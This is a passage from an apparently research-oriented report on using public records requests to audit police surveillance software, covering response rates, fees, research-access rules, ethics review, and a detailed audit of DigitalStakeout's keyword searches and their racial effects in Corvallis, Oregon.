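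Brauneis and Goodman also warned against generalizing from their results. They had picked agencies that appeared to use particular programs, not a random sample, and these agencies were subject to 23 different state laws. The number of agencies asked about each program was also small. Even if the eleven PredPol departments had been a random sample, three successes would be consistent with a true success rate from about 6% to 61%. The study is better evidence of which obstacles exist than of how common they are.

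### Choosing the agencies and fixing the wording

A reply of "no records" is suspicious when researchers write only to a vendor's known customers. The Markup, a nonprofit newsroom, took this approach with Ring, Amazon's doorbell camera company, which had partnerships with more than 2,600 police departments. According to Pulitzer Center's *How To Run a Public Records Audit With a Team of Students* (2024), five journalism students asked 25 of these departments for the email alerts that officers had received from Neighbors, Ring's social platform. Seven departments sent data.

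In May 2019 the transparency activist Emma Best, who had no such list of customers, asked 68 police departments for records about the hacker group Anonymous. In an article on police secrecy, Koningisor counts 11 departments that said they had no records, and many of them were probably telling the truth.

The requests must be worded almost identically for the replies to be comparable. Selin and Butcher (2024), in *How Free Is Information?*, describe the most careful version of the method, although they wrote to state agencies rather than police. On January 7, 2019, they mailed the same request to 248 agencies responsible for agriculture, budgets, commerce, education or health in all fifty states, asking for the names, titles and work email addresses of staff with certain duties. Each letter cited the state's records law, said the information was for academic research and offered to pay up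 to $50.

Request letters about software need more preparation, because clerks may not know where the data are or how to export them. The Markup's students adapted an earlier request that had worked in Brookhaven, and had to explain two unfamiliar email formats to records officers. Testing a letter on one agency first is sensible, since any fault in it will affect every reply once it is sent to many.

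The same request can cover very different numbers of records at different agencies. A large city may have many assault reports from a single day, while a small town may have none. When their first request produced few reports, Walia and colleagues widened it to felonies and then, if necessary, to every crime in a week, until they had at least a few dozen. This worked for them because they wanted documents, but a researcher who wants to compare agencies should record the reply to the original request before changing it.

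A count of replies can also mislead if agencies don't decide independently. Most British police forces refused to say whether they had deals with Palantir, but their chiefs' council had circulated a model refusal, so those replies may amount to little more than one decision. ShotSpotter's 2015 memo to its customers could have had the same effect on replies to requests for gunshot data.

Most surveys of a single police product are small. For example, requests about DigitalStakeout, a social media monitoring tool, went to ten agencies. Volunteers could make these surveys larger. In *Is Your City Using Axon License Plate Cameras?*, Cox (2026) announced that 404 Media was filing requests around the country about Axon's plate readers and invited readers to file their own. The results will be comparable only if everyone sends nearly the same request.

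### Recording silence, fees and partial answers

A survey of agencies needs a cutoff date after which silence counts as a result. The Markup stopped after eight weeks, largely to fit a 15-week class. For VICE's *I Filed 136 Public Records Requests With Police*, a reporter asked 136 police departments in 2023 for data on stolen Kias and Hyundais and counted the replies after about four months. Selin and Butcher allowed two years. Agencies that sent them something took 17 working days on average, but the slowest took 268, so a short cutoff would have missed a few late successes.

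How researchers score silence can also change the result. Selin and Butcher recorded any request that an agency never closed as taking 524 working days, the length of their two-year period. They had five agencies in nearly every state, so one silent agency adds about 105 days to the state's average. Their state averages therefore depend much more on how many agencies went silent than on how fast the others worked.

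A reply of "no records" is the hardest to classify. Koningisor counts such replies separately, Selin and Butcher treat them as denials, and VICE's reporter grouped them with fees, unexplained refusals and broken web forms. Counting them separately seems best because only some are true. An economic development agency in Arkansas told Selin and Butcher that it had no records, but they later found the information on a public website.

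Fee demands should also have their own category, with the amount recorded, since a requester can sometimes get the records by paying or by asking for less. Selin and Butcher refused to pay more than $50, and they treated the Kansas agriculture department's demand for a notarized form as equivalent to a fee above that limit.

Partial releases can make a survey look more successful than it was. Best received records from eight departments, but most sent the same six-page federal memo about Anonymous. A department that releases a software contract but withholds every alert has also sent records, but an auditor could not use them to test the alerts. It would help to decide in advance which document or data field counts as a useful answer.

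### Response rates

| Survey | Records requested | Agencies asked | Sent records | Never answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brauneis and Goodman, PredPol requests only | Records on crime prediction software | 11 police departments | 3 (27%) | — |
| Koningisor, on Best's 2019 requests | Records on Anonymous | 68 police departments | 8 (12%) | 22 (32%), including some that acknowledged the request |
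| Selin and Butcher, 2019 requests | Staff contact details | 248 state agencies | 134 (54%), of which 112 in full | 55 (22%) did not acknowledge the request |
| VICE, 2023 requests | Car theft data | 136 police departments | 67 (49%) | 51 (38%) |
| Pulitzer Center, on The Markup's requests | Alerts from Ring's Neighbors | 25 police departments | 7 (28%) | — |
| Walia and colleagues, 2025 requests | Use of software that hides race | 58 California counties | 51 (88%) answered | 7 (12%) |

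Both surveys about police software had a success rate of a little over a quarter, and the request for car theft data succeeded nearly twice as often. This suggests that departments release ordinary crime data more readily than records about their technology. But the surveys differed in year, cities, how persistent the requesters were and how long they gave departments to respond, so the gap may have other causes.

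California's high rate probably reflects an easy question. The counties had to say how they were carrying out a new state law, and half of them were answering the people who had built the software they used. The rate also counts any answer as a success, however little it contains. At the other extreme, Best's request covered emails and memos about hackers, a subject that police can readily connect to investigations and network security. Fifteen departments refused, citing more than a dozen grounds between them.

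The data a department sends may be unreliable. VICE's reporter counted Houston among the 67 successes, although its figures were absurd and the police did not answer emails asking for a correction. The Markup built its investigation on Los Angeles, whose police sent the most comprehensive data. That was a practical choice, but the most forthcoming agency may not use its software the way the others do.

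Sanders and colleagues read the public records laws and relevant court decisions of all fifty states, so their study has no response rate. They found that most states define a record broadly enough to cover plate-reader photographs and gunshot recordings, but that exemptions can remove much of this coverage. New Jersey, for example, exempts software that an agency obtained under a license forbidding disclosure, so an agency can help create the exemption by signing the license. The journal version, *Is It Just Dumb Luck?* (2024), concludes that officials regularly rely on exemptions even in states with broad definitions.

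Selin and Butcher found little connection between the strictness of a state's public records law and how its agencies answered requests. Agencies led by elected officials were more likely to respond and to fill the request than agencies led by political appointees. Elected sheriffs might therefore be more responsive than appointed police chiefs, but the sample included no police agencies. Selin and Butcher asked for staff lists, which few exemptions cover. The wording of the law probably matters more in requests about police software, where agencies can choose from many exemptions.

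Some refusals depend on who is asking. Selin and Butcher list ten states that restrict who may file a request, and the U.S. Supreme Court ruled in 2013 that states may turn away nonresidents. Every Virginia city but Newport News cited the residency rule to VICE's reporter, who then had state residents file the requests. Officials enforce these rules unevenly. At Virginia's health department, one official rejected Selin and Butcher's request because they lived out of state, and four days later a more junior official sent them the records.

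### Fees and delay

Agencies can charge very different amounts for nearly the same work. Seattle's police billed Best $1.25 and Miami-Dade's billed $131,585 for almost identical requests. In Selin and Butcher's survey, only seven of 248 agencies asked for a fee, and the highest fee was $830.08, from a Michigan department. VICE's reporter likewise found Michigan agencies more likely than others to quote exorbitant fees.

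*Texas Flock records are harder to get and more expensive* (Runnels, 2026), a Texas Tribune story, reports an extreme case. According to Bot Mutiny's summary of the story, *Flock Records Cost $2.3 Million in a Texas City* (2026), a privacy campaigner had sent nearly identical requests to almost 200 law enforcement agencies. The campaigner asked North Richland Hills for communications about its Flock system's errors, misuse and effectiveness. The city wanted $2.3 million in advance to search about a terabyte of messages at $15 an hour. The Tribune equated this with more than 14 years of work, which must mean searching day and night. At 40 hours a week, the search would take one clerk more than 70 years.

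The next highest quote the campaigner could recall was $5,000, and the city of Sealy sent more than 400,000 pages free of charge. Irving is charging another requester $70,000 for records that Carrollton provided free. Some of these differences may come from how each city stores its email. But a city that can search by keyword should not need decades to find messages about camera errors. A very high quote is therefore a good reason to ask how staff plan to search.

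Delay is the other common complaint. *Open and Shut 2023* (2023) cites a 2017 survey by David Cuillier in which 73.9% of journalists, lawyers and open-government advocates called it very or extremely problematic. Most state deadlines for a response are between three and twenty working days, but Selin and Butcher note that courts generally don't enforce them against understaffed agencies. Judges are much less tolerant when the delay is part of a pattern of willful secrecy. Requesters who don't follow up may wait indefinitely. A Florida official recalled a colleague's view of records requests: "If it's important, they'll request it at least three times."

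### When to narrow, appeal or sue

Narrowing a request works best when an agency quotes a large fee or claims that the search is too burdensome. In a case like North Richland Hills, a requester could ask for one administrator's messages with Flock over three months, or for the error reports the city sent to Flock. Narrowing helps little when an agency claims that the whole subject is exempt.

Challenging a denial informally takes very little effort and can work. Raleigh, North Carolina, told VICE's reporter within an hour that it had no responsive records, then cited a state rule that agencies need not create new ones. The reporter replied with a federal ruling that searching a database does not create a record, and two weeks later the city sent everything. The ruling did not bind a North Carolina city, and most other cities in the state ignored the same argument.

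A formal appeal makes sense when an agency has cited an exemption that doesn't fit the record. Researchers running a large survey need to track the procedure in each state. Colorado requesters have to ask for the legal grounds of a refusal in writing. Maryland has an ombudsman who mediates but cannot order release. In Missouri the only appeal is a lawsuit, which must be filed within a year, so a researcher who waits two years to finish coding the replies would lose the right to sue.

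Lawsuits are slow even when they succeed. The Brennan Center's request to a single department, New York's police, took from June 2016 to April 2019. To challenge refusals in every state they surveyed, Brauneis and Goodman might have needed lawyers in 23 state court systems. Even a requester who later recovers legal fees has to cover them in the meantime.

Most researchers can therefore afford to sue over only one or two refusals. The best ones to challenge involve a narrow set of existing records that the agency has agreed to preserve, in a state where no appeals court has settled the question. Other agencies' responses to the same request can serve as evidence. If Carrollton released its Flock records without charge or apparent harm, Irving will find it harder to persuade a judge that the same kind of records would cost $70,000 to produce or endanger police work.

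## Privacy, ethics review and special access for researchers

Academics can ask an agency for access that other requesters don't get, instead of suing. Borradaile and Burkhardt (2020), in *Whose Tweets are Surveilled for the Police*, describe trying this after asking ten agencies for logs from DigitalStakeout, a social media monitoring tool. Several departments had refused, citing the investigation exemption. In January 2020, more than two years after sending the requests, they were still seeking "research exemptions to that exemption." Their study relies on logs from one department, the police in Corvallis, Oregon.

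People use the term "research exemption" for four different rules, which causes confusion. Two can give researchers access to files that are closed to the public, one only lowers fees, and one lets a public university refuse requests for its own data.

### Four rules with one name

Some laws let an agency give researchers files that it may withhold from everyone else. In New York, section 837 of the Executive Law lists the functions of the Division of Criminal Justice Services (DCJS), which keeps the state's criminal history records. According to the New York State Senate's *Functions, powers and duties of division* (2022), one function is to supply data for "bona fide research purposes," which may include confidential and sealed criminal histories. The section doesn't define bona fide research, so the division has a good deal of discretion.

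Access to sealed records matters for audits of pretrial risk scores. Courts use these scores before a case's outcome is known, but New York generally seals cases that end in the defendant's favor. Without the sealed cases, an auditor would test the score mostly on people who were later convicted.

A law like New York's would not have helped Borradaile and Burkhardt, because a log of tweets is not a criminal history record. Washington's exception for research on plate-reader data is closer to what they needed, but it covers only one kind of software and only data that do not identify anyone.

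Federal regulations on criminal history records (28 CFR 20.21) let police and other justice agencies release data to researchers who sign an agreement setting the terms of access. The agreement must limit the data to research or statistical use, keep them confidential and provide penalties for violations. These limits do not apply to conviction data, so they mainly protect people whose arrests never led to a conviction.

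Fee rules make requests cheaper for researchers but don't give them access to closed files. Under the federal Freedom of Information Act, a university or noncommercial scientific institution that wants records for scholarly research pays for copying but not for the agency's search time. The same applies to news organizations. Search fees can be large. The city of North Richland Hills, Texas, which the federal rule doesn't cover, wanted $2.3 million for its Flock messages, all of it for search time.

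Public universities are subject to records laws, but many states shield their unfinished research. Oregon's law (ORS 192.345) exempts writings that faculty at public institutions prepare in connection with research, until someone publicly releases, copyrights or patents them. The public interest can override this exemption, as it can the one for criminal investigations in the same statute. Without the research exemption, someone could ask a public university for files that its auditors have promised to protect. Once the auditors publish, they may have to rely on a privacy exemption instead.

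### What researchers give up

An agency that grants special access can also judge the research question. Leigh Bates, a deputy commissioner at DCJS, told the nonprofit Measures for Justice that the division first considers whether a project is likely to benefit "criminal justice practitioners in New York State." Its lawyers, and often its leaders, then review the request. An official at the state's court administration said her office asks how a project might help improve the courts. An audit that found a risk score unreliable could pass both tests, but the applicant has to convince officials who may not welcome that result. Someone using the public records law ordinarily doesn't have to give a reason.

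The outcome can depend on who applies. Measures for Justice's *A Look Inside the Black Box of New York State's Criminal Justice* (2023) draws on interviews with 36 people, including researchers, advocates and officials. One interviewee said "They always approve my request" and another, discussing the same type of court data, said "We've tried for years to get access." A professor with ample funding and good relationships reported no trouble. Measures for Justice didn't ask for documents to back up these accounts, so the accounts are better evidence of how applicants see the system than of favoritism. Many interviewees also warned against mistaking a shortage of staff for obstruction.

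Special access can be too slow to inform a current debate. Tim Donaher, the public defender for Monroe County, said that DCJS data for the previous six months became available only months later, which made them useless to him in arguments about bail reform.

Researchers usually can't pass the data on, either. For research funded by the Justice Department, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Final disposition of identifiable materials* (2018) bars researchers from publishing anything that could reasonably identify a private person. Unless the parties agree otherwise, researchers must also return identifiable data at the end of the project and keep no copies. A critic who suspects a coding error would then have to apply for the data separately. The Code of Federal Regulations (2022) also restricts such information to research and statistical uses. That protects people in the files from the police,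 but an auditor who noticed that a court had miscalculated someone's score might be unable to tell that person's lawyer.

Journalists often can't get this kind of access. The National Archive of Criminal Justice Data (NACJD) holds restricted data sets from studies the Justice Department sponsored. Under NACJD's *Application Requirements* for most of them, the lead researcher must have a PhD or another terminal degree and a post at a university or research institution. The institution must sign the agreement, and its ethics board must review the proposal. ProPublica's reporters, who obtained COMPAS scores through public records requests and published the data, would probably not have qualified.

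### Asking for a dataset that academics already had

One response is to request the academics' copy of the data. Harvard professors Crystal Yang and Will Dobbie used data from DCJS and the state's court administration to test algorithms for pretrial decisions in New York City. *Equal Protection Under Algorithms* (2020) found that nearly all commonly used algorithms put Black defendants at an unfair disadvantage because they include variables correlated with race. The two alternatives Yang and Dobbie proposed substantially reduced the number of Black defendants detained. Courts and vendors have good reason to check findings like these, and they need the data to do so.

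On January 25, 2024, Scrutinize, a group that campaigns for more open courts in New York, asked DCJS for the dataset it had given the two professors. Its letter, *Request under the Freedom of Information Law, Criminal Cases Case-level Data* (2024), also sought case records back to 2008, including each judge's name, the main charge, the defendant's demographic details and the bail decision. The New York Civil Liberties Union (NYCLU), which represented Scrutinize with a Harvard law clinic, said the state had shared subsets of the data with academic institutions but not with the public. A 2020 law required the state to publish pretrial data only from January 1 of that year onward.

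Scrutinize asked for a file that DCJS had already sent to professors, so the agency could hardly claim that it would have to create a new record or that the file was too hard to find or export. Its best reply would be that the professors received the data under restrictions, whereas Scrutinize's letter said it would make the records public. State rules also distinguish between researchers and the public. According to Justia's *New York Codes, Rules and Regulations*, DCJS may release criminal history data for bona fide research and "statistical summaries" for the public. Summaries are of little use for testing an algorithm, because that requires a row for each case.

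Scrutinize tried to answer the privacy objection in advance. It asked DCJS to leave scrambled docket numbers scrambled and to run any other confidential identifier through a one-way hash, which turns a number into a code that is hard to reverse. The letter cited a 2023 federal appeals ruling that required the immigration agency to replace exempt identification numbers with anonymous ones. The ruling doesn't bind New York's courts on state law, but it supports the approach that California's Supreme Court considered for license plates. A plain hash would be too weak for docket numbers because someone could hash every possible number and look for matches, so the agency would need to add a secret key.

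No result of the request appears to be public. In May 2025 Scrutinize launched a website on more than 1,200 judges. Gothamist's *Judging NY judges* (2025) reports that the site compares how often judges detained people before trial between January 2020 and June 2022. The state must publish data for that whole period, which suggests that Scrutinize did not yet have the older data. But Scrutinize may have preferred recent decisions because New York's bail reform took effect in January 2020.

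The missing years matter because the published data begin in the month the reform took effect. The Data Collaborative for Justice at John Jay College, which the New York State Unified Court System lists as a research user of court data, has studied the period from 2018 to 2024. It found that judges set bail or ordered detention in 15% of misdemeanor cases in 2019 and 5% in 2024, according to Davis Vanguard's *Racial Disparities Persist in New York’s Bail System Despite Reform Efforts* (2026). Someone with only the published data could not calculate the 2019 figure, so they could not check how much the rate changed.

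### People who appear in the logs

Agencies have a better reason for caution when the records name people whom police software monitored without their knowledge. The result log that Corvallis released contained links to 7,240 social media posts. Many of the people who wrote them used their real names and had no way of knowing that DigitalStakeout had filed their posts under titles such as "Narcotics" and "Terror Report." Many of the flagged posts had nothing to do with crime, but in a city of about 54,000 people, a neighbor or employer who saw a name in one of these files might assume that the person had committed one.

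The release may have exposed some people more than the surveillance did. Corvallis's use logs showed that its officers never opened the results of the automated searches, so the first person to read an entry about someone the software had flagged may have been a researcher.

Deleting a post does not remove it from the log. The log included 2,918 tweets from the tool's three automated searches, and by July 2019 about 28% of them were no longer publicly available. Borradaile and Burkhardt left these out of their analysis, but the links remained in the police department's files.

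Redaction works less well for logs of flagged posts than for plates or docket numbers, which an agency can replace with codes. If the agency removes the link to a post, the auditor can't see what the software flagged. If it releases the text without the name, anyone can search for the words and find the author. The person who receives the log therefore has to provide some of the privacy protection.

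Use logs raise the same privacy problem more sharply, because they can contain the names that officers typed in. They also identify officers, whose privacy carries less weight when the question is how they used their powers. New York's highest court held in 2025 that there is "no categorical or blanket personal privacy exemption" for unsubstantiated complaints against officers, as quoted in a later ruling published by the New York State Unified Court System. By the same reasoning, a New York department should have to justify each redaction of an officer's name. Replacing each name with a consistent code would often satisfy both the department and the requester.

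### How Oregon State's ethics board handled the study

Borradaile and Burkhardt went to their university's ethics board after the Corvallis files arrived, because they hadn't known what they would receive. Their colleagues disagreed, roughly along disciplinary lines, about whether the work counted as research on human subjects, and the board spent a full meeting on that question.

The researchers had no contact with anyone in the log, so whether the study was human subjects research depended on whether the information was private. The posts and the log were public, which favored an exemption from review. But few people who post on Twitter expect a company to collect their posts, the police to store them, and a researcher to obtain them through a records request. Borradaile and Burkhardt also cite a survey in which most Twitter users thought researchers should not use tweets without consent.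 The review board decided that the study was human subjects research and approved it as posing minimal risk.

The board waived informed consent, which would have required the researchers to contact the people in the log. Many would not have replied, and those who did might have differed from the rest. Writing to them would also have created a new list of people under surveillance and made a leak more likely.

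In return, the board required its highest level of data protection. The team kept the data on encrypted drives and shared it only through encrypted channels. Before classifying users by race and gender, the team mixed the flagged accounts with other local accounts and stored the names apart from the record of who had been flagged. This also improved the study, because the person classifying the users could not tell which accounts the software had flagged.

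Privacy protections also kept the researchers from hiring online workers to classify the accounts, so three people tested the method on 99 accounts and then one student classified the rest. The team may publish totals and keywords but not the exact tweets or the coded data, because a few demographic details could identify someone in a town that size. Outsiders therefore cannot check the student's judgments about race. They can request the same log from Corvallis, but more of the posts will have disappeared by then.

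These restrictions seem justified. People in the log had done nothing to invite attention, and the study's main findings didn't depend on naming them.

The board's refusal to let the researchers study questions about the use logs is harder to defend. Borradaile and Burkhardt do not report its reasons. It may have worried that the entries showed whom officers had looked up, or that people in Corvallis could recognize an officer from the dates and times. Both are good reasons to forbid names and quotations, but weaker reasons to forbid counting how often officers searched by name rather than by map. Those counts would identify nobody if the numbers were large enough.

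The loss to the audit was serious, because officers' own searches can do more harm than automated ones. During the Oregon Department of Justice's trial of DigitalStakeout, an agent searched for #BlackLivesMatter, found that one of the department's attorneys had posted in support, and wrote a memo describing the posts as possible threats to police. Investigators later found that the agent had broken state law. A search like that would appear in a use log but not in a log of the vendor's preset searches.

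The public still learned some of what was in the Corvallis use logs despite the board's decision. The study reports that officers ignored the automated results and rarely used the software at all. The low use is probably what a city council would most want to know about before renewing the subscription. But readers cannot learn whom the officers searched for, or why.

Researchers who expect similar objections could ask the police to replace the names of people searched for with codes before releasing a use log. The university's ethics board would then have much less identifiable information to worry about. Journalists don't need the board's approval, so a reporter could request the Corvallis use logs and investigate the questions the researchers could not.

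## Auditing a social media monitoring tool from its result logs

Borradaile and Burkhardt could not study the use logs, so they turned to the log of DigitalStakeout's automated searches. They and Alexandria LeClerc, a doctoral student in computer science, used it to study how the software chose posts and whether the people it flagged differed by race from other Twitter users in the area. They answered the first question fairly well for one of the software's three searches, but had too little data to answer the second.

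### Ten requests and one log

In summer 2017 the researchers wrote to ten agencies, including the Georgia Bureau of Investigation and the police in Scottsdale, Arizona. They took the names from a 2016 Brennan Center list of 151 state and local agencies that subscribed to social media monitoring services. They chose DigitalStakeout because it had more subscribers on the list than any other product. Platforms had also reportedly cut off several of its rivals, such as Geofeedia, but not DigitalStakeout.

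The letters asked for "logs of searches that have been input into DigitalStakeout" and for the software's debugging logs. The researchers did not yet have a specific question. Some departments cited the investigation exemption, and at least two other agencies had nothing to release. Oregon's Department of Justice had not subscribed after its trial, and the police in Yakima, Washington, said their officers hadn't used the software.

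Only Corvallis sent logs. One department out of ten is a poor basis for conclusions about how police use the tool, especially since a department that relied on it heavily would have had more reason to call its logs investigative. The findings about the software probably apply more widely, because the Corvallis police said the search terms were DigitalStakeout's preset lists, which other customers may well have had too.

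The log consisted of 83 spreadsheets with links to 7,240 posts on Twitter, Instagram, Facebook, Flickr and YouTube. It covered 13 months between July 2016 and August 2017, with a three-month gap. Most rows had only a link and a time, so the researchers had to look up each post to see what it said. They studied only the roughly 2,900 tweets, because they could collect other tweets from the same area for comparison.

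### Three preset searches

DigitalStakeout had set up three automated searches for Corvallis and named them Narcotics, Terror Report and LE Terms, for "law enforcement."

| Search | Tweets in the log | Still public in July 2019 | Apparent search area |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narcotics | 653 | 549 | Within five miles of Corvallis |
| Terror Report | 192 | 101 | Within five miles of Corvallis |
| LE Terms | 2,073 | 1,442 | Places matching the name "Benton" |

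Corvallis is in Benton County, Oregon. Twitter let customers search for a place by ID code, which matched one exact region, or by name, which it matched loosely. The LE Terms search seems to have used a name, because its results include tweets from Benton City, Washington, and Bentonville, Arkansas. It was the largest of the three searches, with 71% of the tweets.

The other two searches covered the right area but returned only tweets tagged with exact coordinates. A 2013 study that the researchers cite found location tags on 0.85% of all tweets. Someone planning a crime could avoid both searches by leaving the location setting off, which was Twitter's default.

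LE Terms and Terror Report also seem to have had a weekly limit of 100 results. In many weeks their logs contain exactly that number, and the researchers concluded that each search then stopped until the next week began. A threat posted after the hundredth result would not have appeared. In LE Terms, posts from Arkansas and Washington would have counted toward the limit.

An auditor can find faults like these without knowing any of the search terms, by counting each week's results and checking where they came from. The same round number week after week is a strong sign that the tool limits how many results it returns.

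### Reconstructing the keywords

For about the first two months, the Narcotics spreadsheets had a column listing the keywords each post had matched. It contained 39 words, which the researchers sorted into 36 groups of variants, so that "rock," "rocked" and "rocking" counted as one. These words accounted for 68% of the Narcotics tweets that were still public. The researchers wanted to explain the rest and to develop a method that would also work on logs without a keyword column, so they worked out the keywords without using the column and then checked the result against it.

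The method compares the tweets that went into the search with the tweets that came out. For the input, the researchers used Twitter's Premium data service to collect past tweets tagged within five miles of Corvallis. They kept only those posted while the search seemed to be running, judging by the first and last times in each log file. The output was the Narcotics tweets that were still public.

They then listed the candidate words, called P, which occurred in at least one flagged tweet and in no unflagged tweet. If "rain" were a keyword, the search would have flagged every tweet containing it, so one unflagged tweet with the word rules it out. P had 607 groups of words.

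Some flagged tweets contain only one word from P, so that word must have triggered the search. The researchers called such words the necessary words, N, and found 28 groups of them, including "snow," "hop," "high" and "bowl."

Suppose a search flagged the tweets "more snow tonight" and "new dank mascot" but not "class tonight," "more rain" or "new calendar." In "more snow tonight," both "more" and "tonight" occur in unflagged tweets, so "snow" must be a keyword. In "new dank mascot," the keyword could be "dank" or "mascot."

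Tweets like "new dank mascot" are difficult because each has a set of possible keywords, and the auditor needs a list that includes at least one word from every set. Computer scientists call this a hitting-set problem. It usually has many solutions, and the auditor can't tell from the log alone which one matches the vendor's list. Even the shortest solution could be wrong, because the vendor had no reason to keep its list short.

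As a rule of thumb, the researchers took the candidate group most common in the whole Narcotics log for each unexplained tweet. They kept it if it accounted for at least two tweets that the necessary words did not explain. If "dank" turned up in several flagged tweets and "mascot" in only one, they would choose "dank." This gave them 21 groups of likely words, L, including "pot," "bud" and "dank."

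Together, N and L explained 62% of the Narcotics tweets and included 28 of the 36 known groups. Of the eight that the method missed, three occurred only in tweets that were no longer available, and three occurred in a single tweet each. The method had ruled out the other two, "broken" and "yay," because they appeared in unflagged tweets.

The method rejected the word "broken" because four tweets containing it were not flagged, though Twitter or DigitalStakeout may have missed those tweets during an outage. The word occurred in 184 of the 549 available tweets, and adding it to the list raised the share of tweets explained from 62% to 91%. A less strict rule would have kept it, since the search flagged about 98% of the tweets that contained it. The researchers think such a rule would work on a larger log. Without the keyword column, they might never have identified the most productive word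 in the search.

Gaps in the input set can also make P too large. When people delete unflagged tweets, the auditor loses evidence that would have ruled some words out. The researchers report how many real keywords they recovered, but not how many of their choices were wrong. As a partial check, they looked up their words in the Drug Enforcement Administration's list of drug slang and in Urban Dictionary, and found that all but "keg," "malt" and "melt" were drug terms. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because anyone can add a definition to Urban Dictionary, and many ordinary words have a drug meaning there. A better test would run the method on only the two months with a keyword column and count its mistakes.

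The main finding holds without the doubtful words. An automated weather account that reported "broken clouds" posted 178 of the 184 tweets containing "broken," and local breweries posted all 45 tweets containing "hop" or its variants. Together, these tweets made up about 41% of the available Narcotics tweets. "Bowl" matched only tweets about bowling and bowls of food, and "party" matched tweets about children's birthdays. Fifteen of the keyword groups referred to marijuana, which was legal for recreational use in Oregon throughout the period, and many of the tweets they matched came from licensed shops.

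The researchers did not count how many tweets were actually about illegal drugs, so the search's overall false-alarm rate is unknown. They also couldn't reconstruct the other two searches, Terror Report and LE Terms. They had only 101 Terror Report tweets, more than half with links and a quarter with pictures or video, and that search probably used more than keywords. For LE Terms, they couldn't reproduce the faulty search area.

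### The race comparison

The researchers suspected bias because the log seemed to include more people of color than they expected in Corvallis. To test this, they needed to know who could have been flagged. Twitter's terms barred them from using the Premium service to profile people by race, so they collected 1,961 tweets tagged in the area between March and May 2018 through its public service. From these they drew 949 accounts, giving frequent posters a higher chance of selection.

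The researchers classified each account from its name, photos, biography and recent posts. The three people who tested the method agreed fairly well. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect, their agreement was 0.70 for the full set of racial categories and 0.94 for telling individuals from organizations. After removing organizations and anyone whose race they couldn't judge, the researchers were left with these groups.

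| Group | People classified | White | Black | Hispanic | Other | p-value against local users |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local Twitter users | 788 | 71.8% | 6.5% | 11.7% | 10.0% | — |
| Flagged by Narcotics | 148 | 78.4% | 7.4% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 0.23 |
| Flagged by Terror Report | 47 | 83.0% | 4.3% | 10.6% | 2.1% | 0.25 |
| Flagged by either search | 180 | 78.9% | 7.2% | 7.8% | 6.1% | 0.13 |

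The flagged users were somewhat more likely to be white than local Twitter users in general. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the software had picked people without regard to race. Researchers usually call a difference statistically significant when its p-value is below 0.05, and all of these were well above that.

These results are weak evidence that the software treated people equally, because the samples were too small to detect anything but a large difference. The smallest gap that a study can reliably detect depends on the sizes of its groups. For the white share in the Narcotics search, the standard error, a measure of how much the gap would vary by chance, is about

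√(0.718 × 0.282 × (1/788 + 1/148)) ≈ 0.040

To have an 80% chance of detecting a real gap at the usual 0.05 significance threshold, this study would need a gap of about 11 percentage points, or 2.8 times the standard error. The gap in the Narcotics log was 6.6 points. If that were the true gap, a study of this size would find it significant only a little more than a third of the time. The data are consistent with a white share among flagged users anywhere from one point lower to 14 points higher.

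The study could have missed a serious disparity in the share of flagged users who were Black, the figure that matters most to critics of police monitoring. Black users made up 6.5% of the local group, and their share of flagged users would have had to be about twice that for the test to reliably detect a difference.

The paper's abstract correctly describes the sample as too small to determine significance, but its introduction calls the flagged users "representative" of Twitter users in the region. The researchers failed to find a difference, but that does not show there was none.

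Even a complete log from Corvallis would have been too small to settle the question. Reliably detecting a 6.6-point gap would take about 600 flagged people, and the Narcotics log contained only 225 accounts, some of which belonged to organizations. An auditor would have to combine logs from several cities, which is one reason the refusals from other departments mattered so much.

The comparison has other weaknesses. The local tweets date from 2018 and the log from 2016 and 2017, so the researchers had to assume that the local users had not changed much. Also, 102 of the 949 accounts in the local sample appeared in the DigitalStakeout log, and this overlap makes any real difference between the two groups look smaller.

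Comparing the flagged users with the city's residents gives a different result. In the 2010 census, 1.1% of Corvallis residents identified as Black alone, while the researchers judged 7.2% of the people flagged by Narcotics or Terror Report to be Black. In a summary on an Oregon State University blog, Borradaile writes that the flagged tweets seemed to come disproportionately from Black and Hispanic people, given the local population. The figures support this for Black users but hardly for Hispanic users, who were 7.8% of those flagged and 7.4% of residents. Residents described their own race in the census, whereas the researchers judged it from profiles.

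The gap for Black users already existed among local Twitter users in general, so DigitalStakeout's keywords probably didn't create it. It may come from who uses Twitter, who turns on location tags, or who was visiting town. The effect on the people flagged could still be the same, because police who watch a platform on which Black residents are overrepresented will watch Black residents more, even if the keywords are neutral.

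### Results that nobody opened

In Corvallis the flags, which included weather reports and a joke about drugs, probably had little effect on anyone because officers never opened the automated results. The log shows whom the software would have brought to the attention of the police, not whom the police investigated.

The low use also makes it harder to judge what the software missed. In February 2018, police arrested someone for tweets threatening a shooting at Oregon State's campus in Corvallis, after a call to an anonymous tip line. Borradaile counts this as a failure of DigitalStakeout, which the department still subscribed to. The logs end in August 2017, so they don't show whether the software missed the tweets or flagged them and officers ignored the results.

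### Police monitoring since the audit

Later releases have included far larger logs. The Los Angeles police tested ABTShield, a tool from the Polish company EDGE NPD, in October and November 2020. The Brennan Center obtained spreadsheets of nearly two million tweets through a records lawsuit, according to its *Documents Reveal LAPD Collected Millions of Tweets from Users Nationwide*. The trial had some of the same faults as the searches in Corvallis. The volume overwhelmed the system on the first day, and EDGE NPD began capping deliveries at 10,000 tweets per topic per day. The keywords were also very broad. "Trump" occurred 366,859 times and "protest" 222,586 times, according to the Brennan Center's *ABTShield Keywords* (2021).

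A log of that size would solve the problem of small samples, but the Brennan Center explains that the police had removed the usernames and the links to the tweets. An auditor can count the subjects that the software picked up but can't easily compare the people who wrote the posts. Corvallis, by contrast, released the links but not the text. The Los Angeles police apparently never received the vendor's final list of keywords, so a request to the department could not have produced it. The Brennan Center had to count hits using the terms that the police had asked for and the ones EDGE NPD said it was adding.

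Platform rules have not ended police monitoring of social media. According to the Brennan Center, Meta and Twitter prohibited developers from using their data for surveillance after public records requests in 2016 revealed that California police were monitoring protests. But when Borradaile asked Twitter about DigitalStakeout, the company said it was working with the vendor on "carefully reviewed and approved Use Cases." Twitter's terms appeared to forbid the surveillance the researchers were auditing, and the same terms kept them from using its Premium data to study race.

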